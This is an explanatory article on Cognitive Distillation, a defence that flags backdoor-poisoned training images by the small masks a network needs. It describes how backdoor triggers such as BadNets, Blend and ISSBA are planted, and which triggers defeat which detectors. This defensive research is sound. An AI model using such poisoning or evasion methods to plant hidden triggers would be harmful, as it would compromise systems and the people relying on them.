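# Cognitive Distillation: finding backdoored images by the smallest pattern a model needs

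## Backdoor attacks and the search for poisoned images

Cognitive Distillation is a method for finding images that someone has tampered with to plant a hidden rule in an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into classes. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*. This tampering is called a backdoor attack. The attacker chooses a pattern, the trigger, and a target label, then adds images with the trigger to the network's training data. The trained network gives the target label to almost any image with the trigger. On clean samples, meaning images without the trigger, it is about as accurate as a network trained without tampering, so the usual accuracy check on held-out images doesn't reveal the attack.

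Backdoor attacks are practical because few developers make all their own training data. Most download it, buy it or pay crowdworkers to label it, and tens of thousands of images are too many to inspect one by one.

### BadNets

The standard example is the attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described in *BadNets*. They used a small network that correctly read 99.5% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. They copied a random share of the training images and brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, which was dark in every original. Then they gave the copies a false label, added them to the training set and retrained the network. They repeated this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the images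 with the bright pixel.

Gu and colleagues also tested the attack on 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They added these to stop signs and falsely labelled them as speed-limit signs. Each of the three backdoored networks misread more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean samples was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for the network without a backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

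They also found that some first-layer filters in the digit reader responded specifically to the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. A backdoor thus leaves traces in a network's internal activity, and several detectors use these traces.

Backdoor attacks can succeed even when the poisoning rate, the share of poisoned samples in the dataset, is very low. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned samples to a face-recognition set of some 600,000 images. Their attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label, was above 90%. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) compared six attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs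 in ten classes. Four of the six came close to 100% success with 0.5% of the set (250 images) poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports 100% success at a poisoning rate of 1% for models that process program code.

### Kinds of trigger

Later attackers stopped relying on visible stickers as triggers. Their triggers fall roughly into three kinds: patches or scattered pixels, patterns spread over the whole image, and patterns that differ from image to image.

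BadNets is the usual representative of the patches. For patterns spread over the whole image the usual example is Blend, from the work of Chen and colleagues, which mixes a second picture faintly into the photograph. In the experiments on Cognitive Distillation that second picture was a Hello Kitty cartoon. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, write both attacks with one formula. If x is the original image, t the trigger picture and a the opacity of the trigger at each pixel, the poisoned image is

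x′ = (1 − a) · x + a · t.

For BadNets, a is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. For Blend, a is the same small number at every pixel.

Li, Li and colleagues (2020) presented ISSBA, the best-known attack whose trigger changes with the image, in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*. They trained two networks together, an encoder that hides a short text string in an image as faint noise and a decoder that recovers the string. The encoder fits the noise to the image, so no two poisoned images carry the same pattern. The classifier still learns to connect the hidden string with the target label, and the attacker later activates the backdoor by running new images through the encoder.

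These kinds overlap. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), a generator network makes a different trigger for each image, but each trigger covers only a few pixels. A trigger has no effect when copied onto a different image. Attackers also differ in how they treat labels. BadNets gives each poisoned image a false label, which a careful human might notice. A "clean-label" attacker avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class.

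### What a defender can do, and what each side knows

Huang and colleagues divide defence into four tasks. The first is to recover the trigger, usually by searching for a single pattern that pushes images of any class towards one label. The second is to decide whether a given network has a backdoor, though this alone doesn't give the user a usable network. The third is to find the poisoned samples, which requires judging each image separately. The fourth is to remove the backdoor by repairing the network, for instance by cutting out neurons that stay inactive on clean samples or by training the network to unlearn the link between trigger and label.

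Cognitive Distillation detects poisoned samples by computing, for each image, a small part that is enough to keep the network's output unchanged. It flags the images for which that part is unusually small. A defender can run the detector on a training set, delete the flagged images and retrain. The detector can also check incoming images at test time, which Guo and colleagues compare to a firewall because the operator can block a malicious image and trace where it came from. The flagged samples are also useful for repairing a backdoored model, since unlearning a backdoor requires examples of it.

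The difficulty of the search depends on the threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker and defender can do and know. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the training data but has no access to the training process. The defender controls training completely, but does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger, the target class or which samples are poisoned. This attacker is weaker than the one in *BadNets*, where a malicious contractor trains the network and may change any setting or write the network's weights by hand. Because of this restriction, Huang and colleagues used only the triggers from two attacks that originally also modified the training procedure. One of these, an image-warping attack called WaNet, was then too weak to work until they strengthened the distortion.

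At test time, the defender also has a small set of images known to be clean and can use them to work out what a normal score is. For a training set, Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off from the distribution of that set's own scores. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) nevertheless count Cognitive Distillation among the detectors that need clean samples to be accurate, which they consider a practical drawback for a defender whose only data came from an untrusted source.

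### Five other detectors

Huang and colleagues compared their method with five earlier ones, each of which uses a different trace of the poisoning.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses the activations of the network's last hidden layer to find poisoned samples. Clean and poisoned samples with the same label tend to form separate groups there because the network arrived at that label for different reasons. The method splits each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as poisoned if two clusters fit the data well or if the smaller one is suspiciously small.

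In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) also use internal features, but they compute the direction along which the features of a class vary most. Poisoned samples tend to lie far from the class average along that direction, so the method scores each image by the square of that distance.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the suspect image with many others and uses entropy to measure how much the predicted label varies. Predictions for a clean image change with whatever is blended in, while a trigger tends to force the same label every time, so low entropy suggests that the image contains a trigger.

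Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) analyse the image rather than the classifier in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. They use a discrete cosine transform to break each image down into coarse and fine spatial patterns. Natural photographs consist mostly of gradual changes, whereas many triggers add abrupt, high-frequency ones. They train a separate network to recognise these abrupt changes, using images with artificial blocks, noise and blends.

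The isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning uses the training loss, which measures how wrong the network is about each image during training. Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images drops much faster in the first few passes through the data, because a trigger is easier to learn than a real object. They therefore set aside the images with the lowest loss.

All of these traces can be weak or absent. STRIP needs a trigger that works on top of any picture, and Li and colleagues designed ISSBA to violate that condition. Zeng and colleagues themselves constructed smooth triggers without the high-frequency residue. Loss is informative only for a while, because some poisoned samples keep a high loss early on, and after about twenty passes many clean samples have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore aims to isolate a small set of samples that are reliably poisoned, such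 as 1% of the data when 10% is poisoned. This is enough for unlearning but leaves most of the poisoned samples in the dataset.

The theoretical guarantee for Spectral Signatures is harder to meet when poisoned images are rarer. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, and let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of the features, in any direction, within the clean group and within the poisoned group. Tran and colleagues proved that their score separates the two groups almost completely if the squared distance between the group averages is at least 6σ²/ε. The required distance is about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and more than 24σ when 1% is. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with smaller distances. The method also requires an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, since it deletes one and a half times that number from each class.

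Under the threat model of Huang and colleagues, nobody supplies that bound, and the other detectors also ran without the data they were designed to use. STRIP blended suspect images with training images that might be poisoned, and the frequency detector was trained on a different dataset of German traffic signs. The comparison is realistic for a defender who knows nothing, but it doesn't test each detector under its intended conditions.

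### Measuring a detector

A detector gives every image a score, and the defender flags all images beyond some threshold. A looser threshold catches more poisoned samples but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of poisoned samples caught against the share of clean samples wrongly flagged, across all thresholds. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that the detector ranks a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

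The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned, instead of the share of clean images that are wrongly flagged. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the poisoning rate, which is 5% in the main experiments on Cognitive Distillation.

AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely for the same ranking. If 50 of 1,000 images are poisoned, a detector might rank 50 odd-looking clean images as the most suspicious, then all 50 poisoned images, then the other 900 clean ones. Each poisoned image outranks 900 of the 950 clean images, so the AUROC is 94.7%. But a defender who works down the list deletes 50 clean images before reaching the first poisoned one. Precision is 1 in 51 at that point and rises to only 50% at the last poisoned image. Averaging precision over the 50 poisoned images gives an AUPRC of about 31%. If there were 950 poisoned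 images instead, with 50 clean images still ranked ahead of them and 900 behind, the AUROC would still be 94.7% but the AUPRC would be about 84%.

Real detectors behave like this. Against BadNets on one network, STRIP had an AUROC of 94.82% and an AUPRC of 37.09%.

Statisticians disagree about whether to give more weight to the AUROC or the AUPRC. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that the receiver operating characteristic curve can make a classifier look deceptively good when one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that rarity alone does not make the AUPRC better for comparing models. For poisoned images, the choice depends on what the defender wants to know. The AUROC measures ranking quality regardless of how common poisoned images are,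 so it is convenient for comparing detectors across poisoning rates. Precision is more useful to someone about to delete every flagged image, because it shows what share of the deleted images would be clean.

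## How the method extracts a minimal pattern

Cognitive Distillation finds the small part of an image that is enough to preserve the network's output. It does this by optimizing a mask, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position that sets how much of that pixel to keep. Because this requires a trained network, a defender with a suspect dataset first trains one on the whole dataset, including the poisoned samples, and then computes a mask for every image.

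### The objective

Huang and colleagues write the problem as

minimize over m: ‖f(x) − f(x_cp)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m),

where

x_cp = x ⊙ m + (1 − m) ⊙ δ.

Here x is the image, f(x) is the network's output for it, m is the mask and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The vector δ is a random colour, with red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. The result, x_cp, is the cognitive pattern, which is the part of the image that the mask keeps, with the random colour in place of the rest. Each mask entry applies to all three colour channels of a pixel. If a pixel's red value is 0.8, its mask entry is 0.25 and the random red value is 0.4, the pattern's red value at that pixel is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5. The formula has the same form as the one for BadNets and Blend, except that the defender lays a plain colour over the image instead of a trigger.

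The bars with the subscript 1 denote the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a set of numbers. The first term adds up how far each number in the network's output moves when the pattern replaces the image. The second term is the mask size multiplied by a weight α, so it favours masks that keep little. The third term is the mask's total variation (TV), which measures how much neighbouring entries differ, multiplied by a weight β. Scattered dots have a higher total variation than a compact region of the same size, so this term favours smooth masks.

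The method has two versions. CD-L preserves the logits, the raw class scores (ten on CIFAR-10) that the network produces before turning them into probabilities. CD-F preserves the deep features, the activations of the last convolutional layer, from which the network computes the logits. In principle CD-F is stricter, because identical features guarantee identical logits, while different features can produce the same logits.

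Both versions allow some change in the output if it makes the mask sufficiently smaller, and α sets how much weight mask size gets. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixel positions. With α = 0.01, the value for CD-L, a mask that keeps everything adds 0.01 × 1,024 = 10.24 to the objective, while one that keeps only a 3 × 3 patch adds 0.09. Ignoring the smoothness term, the patch gives a lower objective if filling the rest of the image with a random colour changes the ten logits by less than 10.15 in total. Removing a single pixel from the mask lowers the size term by 0.01, so the optimizer should keep a pixel only if removing it would change the logits by more than that. The mask can therefore be very small when a trigger determines the output on its own.

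"Minimal" thus means minimal at a given α, because the smallest pattern a network needs for an image depends on how much change in the output the defender accepts.

### Why the removed pixels get a random colour

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues build the objective up from a simpler one:

minimize over m: ‖f(x) − f(x ⊙ m)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁.

This version turns removed pixels black, which is a problem for pixels that are already black. A black pixel has the value 0, and 0 times any mask entry is still 0. Lowering the entry reduces the penalty without changing the output, so the optimizer removes the pixel even if the network relies on it. The BadNets trigger in these experiments was a small black-and-white grid, and the masks picked out only its white squares. In clean photographs of a horse and a peacock, the masks missed the dark parts of the animals for the same reason.

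Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the black with the random colour δ. A black pixel now changes when the mask removes it, and the first term rises if the network was using that pixel. The masks then also covered the black squares of the trigger and the dark parts of the animals.

The program draws a new colour δ at every step of the optimization. With any fixed colour, masking a pixel of that colour would leave it unchanged, as happens with black pixels when the fill is black. Redrawing also makes the pattern work against many backgrounds, so the mask can't rely on one that happens to produce the right output. Each step uses a single colour for the whole image, so the removed area is flat rather than speckled.

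The last addition, the total variation term, was meant to make the masks smoother and easier to interpret by treating the neighbours of an important pixel as important too. With it, the masks of clean samples traced the outline of the main object.

### Running the search

The program first runs the original image through the network and stores the output as its target. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. For each pixel position the program keeps a free number u, which can take any value, and converts it into a mask entry with a scaled tanh function. Tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the result gives a valid mask entry:

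m = (tanh(u) + 1) / 2.

In the forward pass of each step, the program draws a colour, builds the cognitive pattern, runs it through the network and adds up the three terms. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each u would affect the total, and adjusts every u to reduce the total. Adam, a standard optimizer, sets the size of each adjustment using running averages of past gradients. After 100 steps the program stops, and the sum of the mask entries is the image's score.

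The learning rate, which scales the adjustments, is 0.1. Huang and colleagues also set both of Adam's averaging constants to 0.1 instead of the usual 0.9 and 0.999, so each adjustment depends almost entirely on the latest gradient. Under these settings, each u can move by at most 0.1 per step and 10 over the whole run, which is ample because tanh(3) is already 0.995.

For CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, α is 0.01 for CD-L and 0.001 for CD-F. Both values are ten times smaller for a set of ImageNet photographs, which measure 224 × 224 pixels and have 49 times as many positions as CIFAR-10 images. With the CIFAR-10 setting for CD-L, the penalty on a full mask would be about 502 for these photographs, compared with 10.24 for CIFAR-10. The smaller α reduces the penalty to about 50. The smoothness weight β is 10 in all these cases.

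The README of the released program, *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"*, lists the same settings for CD-L, with α under the name "gamma". It omits whether the program sums or averages each term, which makes a large difference. For example, a mask that is 1 in a 3 × 3 patch away from the image border and 0 everywhere else has 12 places where a 1 lies next to a 0, so its total variation is 12 if the program sums the differences. With β = 10, the smoothness term alone would then add 120 to the loss, and keeping the whole image, which adds 10.24, would always give a lower loss. If the program averages over the 1,024 positions, the smoothness term for the same patch adds only about 0.12. Since Huang and colleagues obtained small masks at β = 10, averaging seems more likely.

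The same question applies to the first term. If the program averages the change over the ten logits, a pixel has to change them by 0.1 in total, not 0.01, to be worth keeping. The penalties of 10.24 and 0.09 follow from the published formula, but the program may balance the terms differently.

### How much the settings matter

Huang and colleagues tested five values of α between 0.001 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned. They averaged each attack's results over several network architectures. The AUROC was stable for all attacks when α was between 0.005 and 0.05. Clean and poisoned samples become harder to tell apart when α is too high, which removes too much from every image, or too low, which leaves too much in.

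A real defender can't choose α this way, because computing an AUROC requires knowing which images are poisoned. Huang and colleagues suggest extracting patterns for a few images and choosing an α at which the patterns mostly show the main object. This relies on human judgement, but the stable range spans a factor of ten, so a rough choice should be good enough on images like those in CIFAR-10.

The smoothness weight matters much less. Changing β from 1 to 100 made the masks visibly smoother but had no significant effect on detection. The test didn't include values below 1, so it doesn't show how well the detector would work without the smoothness term. As evidence for the random colour, the appendix compares example masks from the three versions of the objective, but not their detection scores.

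Other kinds of images may need different settings. For an experiment on face photographs, Huang and colleagues raised β to 1,000, used 300 steps instead of 100 and lowered the learning rate to 0.075.

### Computing cost

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. At 100 steps per image, processing the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 requires 5 million passes in each direction. Training the network for 60 epochs, or complete rounds through the data, requires 3 million. These counts come from multiplying the published settings and are not measured running times.

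Extracting the masks takes 100 passes per image, and training takes one pass per image per epoch. Regardless of the number of images, the ratio between the two depends only on how many epochs the defender trains for.

| Dataset | Training images | Epochs | Passes for training | Passes for masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 60 | 3.0 million | 5.0 million |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 40 | 1.6 million | 3.9 million |
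| ImageNet subset | 100,000 | 200 | 20 million | 10 million |

The time difference may be smaller than the CIFAR-10 figures suggest, because the backward pass for a mask doesn't need gradients for the network's weights. For someone who trains a network once, the method adds roughly as much computation as another training run. It adds relatively more at test time, when classifying an image takes one forward pass and checking it with Cognitive Distillation takes another 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

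### Neural Cleanse, Meaningful Perturbation and LIME

Several older methods also use masks to find out what a network responds to. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, is the closest one among backdoor defences. It recovers triggers by searching, for each class t, for a mask m and a pattern Δ that solve

minimize over m and Δ: CE(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ), t) + α‖m‖₁.

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives class t a high probability. The mask in Neural Cleanse marks the area the pattern covers, whereas in Cognitive Distillation it marks the part of the image that remains. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that makes the network classify images of any class as t. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the network probably has a backdoor with that class as its target.

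Neural Cleanse produces one trigger per class and classifies the whole network as clean or backdoored, while Cognitive Distillation produces a mask and a score for each image. Because Neural Cleanse searches for a single pattern that works on every image, it is poorly suited to attacks whose trigger changes from image to image, and Huang and colleagues cite several newer attacks that evade it. It also needs one search per class, which would mean 200 searches for the ImageNet subset, whereas the number of passes in Cognitive Distillation doesn't depend on the number of classes.

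Fong and Vedaldi's Meaningful Perturbation (2017) is a method for explaining a network's prediction on a single image. It changes the image in almost the same way, x ⊙ m + (1 − m) ⊙ φ, where φ is a constant colour, noise or a blurred version of the image. Unlike δ, the replacement follows the same rule at every step. The larger difference is the goal. Huang and colleagues describe Meaningful Perturbation as a search for what one can remove from a picture of a cat so that the network no longer sees a cat. It therefore penalizes ‖1 − m‖₁, the amount removed. (The formula they print for it minimizes the cross-entropy for the target class, which would reward keeping the cat. Their description requires the opposite sign.)

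Deletion and preservation can give different results for the same image. Suppose a network can recognize a cat from either its face or its tail alone. A deletion mask has to remove both to change the label, while a preservation mask needs to leave only one to keep it.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a network's prediction using a simpler surrogate model. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes the procedure for images. LIME divides the picture into patches called super-pixels and makes many copies, each with some patches hidden behind a fixed reference colour. It then fits the surrogate, such as a linear regression, to predict the network's output from which patches are visible. The surrogate's weights show how much each patch contributes.

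LIME's result is coarser than a mask with one entry per pixel, and a trigger of a few pixels may share a super-pixel with ordinary background. A fixed reference colour can also cause the problem that Huang and colleagues found with black, since hiding a patch that is already that colour changes nothing. But LIME works with any model whose predictions the user can obtain, while Cognitive Distillation needs gradients and therefore access to the network's internals.

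All three methods explain or search for one chosen class at a time. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that a LIME surrogate can explain only one class, so users usually fit separate surrogates for the two or three most likely classes. Cognitive Distillation needs no class label, because its target is the network's own output on the original image. This helps a defender who doesn't know the attacker's target class and can't trust the dataset's labels. But a defender could give Meaningful Perturbation or LIME the network's predicted class for each image, so the advantage over them isn't decisive.

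Preserving the whole output makes a bigger difference. Suppose the logits for a picture are 8 for cat and 6 for dog, and a mask lowers the dog score to 1 without affecting any other score. The network still predicts a cat, with more confidence, so the change would improve an objective based on the cross-entropy for "cat". In CD-L the change adds 5 to the first term, as much as keeping 500 pixels adds to the mask penalty at α = 0.01. The mask has to preserve the details that make this cat look a little like a dog as well as those that make it look like a cat. A clean sample can therefore need a large mask even when a small part of the image would be enough for the right label.

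## Small masks as a sign of poisoning: the detector and its results

Poisoned images had smaller masks than clean ones, even when the trigger covered the whole image. Huang and colleagues first examined this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. For each attack, they poisoned 5% of the training images, trained a network on the resulting set and computed masks for the images.

For a clean image, the mask was large and followed the main object. For BadNets and two other attacks with small or scattered triggers, the mask picked out the key part of the trigger. The other eight attacks change the entire image. They include Blend, WaNet, an Instagram colour filter called Nashville, and SIG, which adds a repeating signal. The masks for these attacks were also small, with scattered pixels mostly away from the main object.

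### Why a large trigger can leave a small mask

Huang and colleagues conjecture that the link between a trigger and its label is simpler than the links a network learns from natural images. A network must recognise cats across many poses, colours and backgrounds, but one small part of a trigger may be enough to predict the attacker's label. Once the network relies on that part, its loss on the poisoned samples is low, so further training does little to teach it the rest of the trigger.

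Li and colleagues observed that loss falls rapidly on poisoned samples, which fits this explanation. But neither finding measures simplicity directly. A small mask means that few pixels are enough to preserve the output, and the simpler link is an interpretation of this.

Any detector needs some assumption of this kind. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that backdoors are impossible to detect in a general sense. It assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and derives from this a detector with theoretical guarantees. Cognitive Distillation instead assumes that a backdoor depends on unusually few pixels, and its support comes from experiments.

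One of these experiments tested whether a network could learn the backdoor from a reduced trigger. Huang and colleagues converted each mask to zeros and ones, with a cut-off of 0.05, and combined the poisoned image x_bd with its clean original x:

x′_bd = m ⊙ x_bd + (1 − m) ⊙ x.

The trigger stays where the mask is 1, and clean pixels replace it everywhere else. For the eight whole-image attacks, this reduced the trigger from 100% to about 40% of the image. ResNet-18 networks trained on the reduced triggers had almost the same attack success rates as those trained on the full triggers. The rate rose slightly for SIG, WaNet and FC, an attack that adds optimized noise.

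The test images still carried the full trigger, so the experiment shows that a network can learn the backdoor from training images that contain only 40% of the trigger. It doesn't show that 40% of the trigger would activate the backdoor at test time, or that a network trained on the full trigger ignores the rest. Huang and colleagues also don't report a run with a random 40% of each trigger, so random pixels might work as well as the ones the mask selected.

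Forty percent of a CIFAR-10 image is about 410 of its 1,024 pixels, which is a large area for a supposedly small pattern. The cut-off explains part of this, because a mask entry of 0.06 adds only 0.06 to the mask size but counts as a whole pixel in the reduced trigger.

### The decision rule

The detector flags an image if its mask size is at most a threshold t:

flag x if ‖m‖₁ ≤ t.

For a training set, Huang and colleagues suggest flagging images whose masks are much smaller than the mean or median of the set. At test time, the defender computes masks for some images known to be clean and sets

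t = μ − γσ,

where μ is the mean of their mask sizes, σ is the standard deviation and γ controls how strict the rule is. If the clean masks have a mean size of 200 and a standard deviation of 50, the threshold is 150 at γ = 1 and 100 at γ = 2. A higher γ flags fewer clean images but may miss more poisoned ones.

### Results for twelve attacks

In their main evaluation, Huang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the images and tested selected combinations of 12 attacks, three datasets and six network architectures. They ran 11 attacks on five architectures with CIFAR-10, BadNets on the same five with German traffic signs (GTSRB), and BadNets and ISSBA on two architectures with the ImageNet subset. This produced 64 networks, 55 of which were CIFAR-10 classifiers.

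CD-L, the logit version, had an average AUROC of 96.45% on training data and 94.90% on test data. CD-F, the feature version, averaged 92.66% and 91.74%. The earlier method with the highest average was the frequency detector, at 84.62% on training data. That figure covers only CIFAR-10, because Huang and colleagues had trained the detector on GTSRB and would have needed another one for the larger ImageNet photographs. On the same 11 CIFAR-10 attacks, CD-L averaged 95.55%, a lead of about 11 points.

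The averages below are for the CIFAR-10 training set and weight each attack equally. The last column gives each detector's worst result on any single attack.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC for any attack |
|---|---|---|
| CD-L | 95.55% | 88.96% (DFST) |
| CD-F | 90.70% | 82.05% (Smooth) |
| Frequency | 84.62% | 51.32% (Smooth) |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 84.00% | 56.66% (WaNet) |
| STRIP | 79.80% | 51.62% (Nashville) |
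| Activation Clustering | 78.40% | 69.59% (Trojan) |
| Spectral Signatures | 62.01% | 40.78% (CL) |

DFST changes the style of the image with a generator network, Smooth adds a trigger without abrupt changes, Trojan adds a watermark patch, and CL is a clean-label attack that combines a patch with noise.

CD-L's main advantage was that no attack defeated it completely. The frequency detector did little better than guessing on Smooth, a trigger that the detector's inventors had designed to avoid high frequencies. STRIP did little better than guessing on Nashville, and it scored below 59% on DFST and Smooth. On five of the 11 attacks, another detector beat CD-L, but the margin was less than one percentage point except on BadNets.

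Spectral Signatures did worst. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its need for the attacker's target label, which the defender didn't know in these tests.

CD-L's AUROC fell most between training and test data on CL, from 98.75% to 85.31%. Failed triggers probably explain part of the drop. GoogLeNet assigned the attacker's label to only 53.6% of triggered test images, and CD-L's test AUROC on that network was 65.27%. When a trigger fails, the network presumably classifies the image by its ordinary content, so the mask should be about as large as for a clean sample. Missing such an image does less harm because the attack has already failed.

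Huang and colleagues trained all the networks without data augmentation (random changes to training images, often used to improve accuracy) because augmentation can weaken attacks. The average attack success rate was 97.91%, so the results are mostly for strong backdoors.

The CIFAR-10 experiments also covered poisoning rates from 1% to 10%. Even at 1%, most attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time. Cognitive Distillation had a good AUROC throughout this range, with slight drops for Blend, DFST, Smooth and WaNet above 5%. Anti-Backdoor Learning, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures were much more sensitive to the rate. The frequency detector was more stable than those three, as expected, because it never uses the poisoned network.

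### BadNets

BadNets has one of the simplest triggers in the evaluation, yet STRIP detected it better than CD-L on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 97.89% compared with 94.03%. The results for individual networks, all on training data, show where the difference comes from.

| Dataset | Network | CD-L AUROC | CD-L AUPRC | STRIP AUROC | STRIP AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 99.98% | 99.92% | 94.82% | 37.09% |
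| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 98.68% | 64.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 99.73% | 97.18% | 98.15% | 62.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActivationResNet-101 | 74.10% | 12.78% | 98.65% | 64.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | 96.34% | 67.80% | 99.13% | 75.62% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 72.69% | 10.33% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 97.35% | 44.90% | 68.38% | 8.27% |
| GTSRB | MobileNetV2 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 58.63% | 5.91% |
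| GTSRB | PreActivationResNet-101 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 39.14% | 3.69% |
| GTSRB | GoogLeNet | 99.06% | 67.97% | 47.47% | 4.61% |
| ImageNet subset | ResNet-18 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 98.94% | 77.01% |
| ImageNet subset | EfficientNet-b0 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 93.16% | 33.11% |

STRIP's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from a single network, PreActivationResNet-101, a 101-layer relative of ResNet-18. Without that network, CD-L would average 99.01% and STRIP 97.70%. Even with it, CD-L has a higher average AUPRC than STRIP, 75.54% to 60.81%. On GTSRB, CD-L averages 99.28% AUROC, while STRIP does only slightly better than guessing.

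The failure on PreActivationResNet-101 was severe. The backdoor worked on every triggered test image, but CD-L's AUPRC was 12.78%, not far above the 5% expected from guessing. At test time, with γ = 1, the detector found only 44% of the poisoned images. CD-L also had its lowest AUROC among the five architectures on this network for seven of the 11 CIFAR-10 attacks. But it had a perfect AUROC on GTSRB with the same architecture, so the architecture alone can't explain the failure. Huang and colleagues offer no explanation.

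On CIFAR-10, CD-L worked best with ResNet-18, where its average AUROC over the 11 attacks was 99.13%, compared with 90.33% for PreActivationResNet-101. The example masks and the simplified-trigger experiment also used ResNet-18, so a defender should expect less clean separation from other networks. A defender who controls training could use ResNet-18 to clean the data and then train a different network on what remains. ResNet-18 isn't always the best choice for this, however, since it gave CD-L its lowest AUROC on GTSRB.

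Architecture mattered even more for CLIP, a method that trains networks to match images with captions. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cognitive Distillation, tested on a patch trigger, had an AUROC of 97.17% with a ResNet-50 image network but 8.40% with a vision transformer. A score so far below 50% means the poisoned images usually had larger masks than the clean ones.

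### How many flagged images are poisoned

Even a perfect ranking can lead to many false alarms if the threshold is too loose. Huang and colleagues tested the threshold rule with γ = 1, using 1% of the clean training images to compute the mean and standard deviation. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with BadNets, CD-L flagged 100% of the poisoned test images and 14.54% of the clean ones.

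Among 10,000 images with a poisoning rate of 5%, there are 500 poisoned images and 9,500 clean ones. The detector would flag all 500 poisoned images and about 0.1454 × 9,500 = 1,381 clean ones. The precision is

500 / (500 + 1,381) ≈ 27%.

Nearly three out of four flagged images would be clean. At a poisoning rate of 1%, with the same two error rates, only about 6.5% of flagged images would be poisoned.

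The low precision comes from the threshold, not the ranking. CD-L's AUPRC on the same test was 99.99%, so a lower threshold would have separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly. If clean mask sizes follow a bell curve, about 16% of them lie more than one standard deviation below the mean, so γ = 1 flags roughly that share of clean images whatever the attack. With γ = 2 the share would be about 2.3%, and precision would rise to about 70% if all the poisoned images still fell below the threshold.

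The images used to set the threshold also matter. For ISSBA on the ImageNet subset, CD-L had a test AUROC of 99.99% with ResNet-18, yet the rule flagged 53.62% of the clean test images. At most half of any set of numbers can lie one standard deviation or more below the set's mean, so the clean test images must have had smaller masks, on the whole, than the clean training images used to set the threshold. A defender would do better to set the threshold with clean images the network wasn't trained on.

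Across all 64 networks, CD-L detected 88.39% of the poisoned test images and flagged 16.92% of the clean ones. At 5% poisoning, about 22% of the images it flags would therefore be poisoned. These errors come partly from the threshold and partly from how CD-L ranks the images. Its average AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 76.78% on training data and 71.69% on test data. Both are well below its average AUROCs of about 95%, but well above the 51.96% and 38.20% of Activation Clustering, the next best of the earlier methods with reported AUPRCs.

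### Using the scores to remove a backdoor

A defender can also use the ranking without dividing the whole dataset into clean and poisoned images. Huang and colleagues tried this with the unlearning step of Anti-Backdoor Learning. They took the 2.5% of images with the smallest masks as the poisoned set and the 70% with the largest masks as the clean set, and left out the rest. They then trained the backdoored network for five more epochs, raising its loss on the poisoned set and lowering it on the clean set.

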